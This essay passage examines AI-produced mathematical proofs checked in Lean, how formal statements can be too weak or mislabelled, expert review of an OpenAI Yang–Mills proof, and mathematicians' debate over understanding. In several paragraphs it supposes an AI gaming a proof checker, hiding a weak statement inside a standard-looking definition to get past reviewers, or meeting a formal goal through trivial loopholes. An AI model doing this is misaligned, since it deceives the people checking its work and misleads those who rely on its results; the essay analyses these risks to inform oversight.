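The AI proofs are not always so alien. Henry Yuen, a researcher in quantum computing, showed in 2016 that players who share quantum entanglement become less likely to win every copy of a game as the number of copies grows. He left open whether their chances fall exponentially fast, and an OpenAI model has now proved that they do. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his paper stopped and adds techniques that specialists in other fields, taken together, probably know. The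 language models in Abreu and colleagues' experiments similarly combined facts that no single expert had. Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because it has a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it.

Machine checking still requires some trust. Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, and an AI trained to satisfy the checker might find another. But Lean's kernel is small enough for people to examine, unlike a reward model. Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician it asked to look at the code had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores because their own computer ran out of memory.

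### Whether the theorem is the right one

That mathematician's blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), includes a two-line example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and the example translates it as

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof.

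Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. Suppose a file defines a prime as any odd number above 1. Lean would accept a short proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, because any two consecutive odd numbers above 1, such as 7 and 9, would count. The theorem could still be named the twin prime conjecture. When an AI writes both the statement and the proof, the mistakes that survive will tend to be of this kind, because the AI can prove a statement that is too easy.

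A theorem's familiar name is therefore weak evidence of what has been proved. In *New Member* (2025), Washburn asked Lean users for feedback on 9,250 lines of code ending in a theorem named after Yang–Mills existence. The work rested on his own framework, Recognition Science. If such a file compiles in Lean, the theorem follows from the file's definitions and assumptions, but those definitions may not describe the theory physicists mean.

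Even experts may struggle to read a formal statement. Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The Xena post says its author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and it calls Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is decent evidence against some errors, such as a definition that leaves out a real group, because nobody could then prove the list complete. But the proof would still go through if a definition let in too many groups.

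OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of its October results, and in about 38 of them the gap is much plainer because the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed that Lean checked the main result, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe it had.

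The Yang–Mills proof received the closest outside scrutiny. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five chaired by the physicist David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten. In early November the committee was comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It was also checking that the formal proof matched the written one.

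On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. This was the hard question, because a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. The formal statement OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. For instance, a much simpler theory might satisfy a statement that required only some quantum theory with certain general properties. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

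So even this case required an accurate model of intent, which five people had in their heads. Lean made their job manageable. In Axiom's case, people have to read 5,600 lines of definitions instead of 43.1 million lines of proof. The errors they are looking for are also mostly honest mistakes. An AI trying to get a weak statement past them could hide the weakness in a definition that looks standard.

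### Whether mathematicians wanted more than proofs

In early September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reported that 10,000 AI agents were involved. About a week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the race to solve such problems. Terence Tao, who posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), was one of them. The signers accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The signers fear a flood of true statements without any of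 this.

Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign, but he tells a story in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that shows what people can gain from a problem they never solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes, and he learned a lot even though he failed. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He then discovered that repeatedly taking gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a constant row of *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*).

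Others value the results more. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and thinks people who believe mathematical truths exist independently of us should welcome a machine that finds more of them. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the result exciting in itself, as Ars Technica reported in *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

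The signers' desire for understanding is older than the AI proofs. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians produce human understanding. This desire was easy to overlook because anyone who solved a hard problem nearly always understood the solution. Mathematicians' past work was therefore consistent with wanting either solutions or understanding, much as Barnes's photos of huskies were consistent with both "looks like a wolf" and "stands on snow".

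An AI that learned only from what mathematicians reward might well have concluded that they wanted solutions, since seven famous problems each carried a million-dollar prize. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees with the signers about understanding but finds it strange to blame machines for producing what universities have long rewarded. Departments count papers, and committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. An AI that had also read Thurston would have had a better chance of working out what mathematicians wanted, which supports Armstrong's view that people's writing reveals wants that their behaviour leaves unclear.

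Part of the want seems to be new. At the field's international congress in July, Tao argued that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Before 2026, few can have settled whether they would rather have an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis now or wait ten years for one that a graduate student could follow, because nobody could offer them the choice. There is also a conflict between people such as Tao and Nguyen, and probably within many of them, since someone can long to know whether a conjecture is true and still be sorry to learn it from a machine. Most plausibly, the want was there all along, but mathematicians are only now deciding how much they would give up for it.

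An AI could ease the conflict by explaining its proofs, but Lean can't check whether an explanation gives anyone real understanding. Readers would have to judge that, and Balepur and colleagues found that people are poor judges of which plans will help them. Yuen found the document OpenAI supplied about its model's reasoning interesting but opaque. And if part of what mathematicians want is for students to develop ideas by struggling with problems, as Gowers did, even a perfect explanation wouldn't replace that struggle.

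### Plans with no formal statement

Theoretical physics is close to mathematics but already lacks some of what makes Lean work. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju built from 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it responded that the mistakes were in the human solutions. It turned out to have answered 49 of the 50 correctly, so training on the original answers would have penalised the model for some correct answers.

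The physicists could recognise their errors because the problems were well-defined calculations. Raju does not plan a second version because the harder remaining questions are open research problems with no known answers. 果壳 reports that researchers have already used Astra to develop a new proposal about quantum gravity, but that neither an experiment nor a proof checker can confirm it.

Formal proof could help a little with the nuclear waste store. Engineers might write down equations for how water moves through the rock and ask an AI to prove that, if those equations hold, almost no waste will escape in 100,000 years. Lean could check the proof however long it was, but it couldn't check whether the equations describe the real rock. Geologists would at least know which assumptions to test, although they could test them over only a tiny part of that time.

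For a new kind of society, someone would first have to turn a hope such as "the courts protect poor regions" into a formal statement. Suppose they required poor regions to win at least half their cases. An AI could satisfy this with a constitution that lets those regions bring only trivial cases. The Yang–Mills committee could recognise a weak statement because physicists and mathematicians already had standard definitions to compare it with, and could demand a stronger one before anyone relied on the result. No such definitions exist for a good society, so citizens might discover what the statement left out only after years of living under the constitution.
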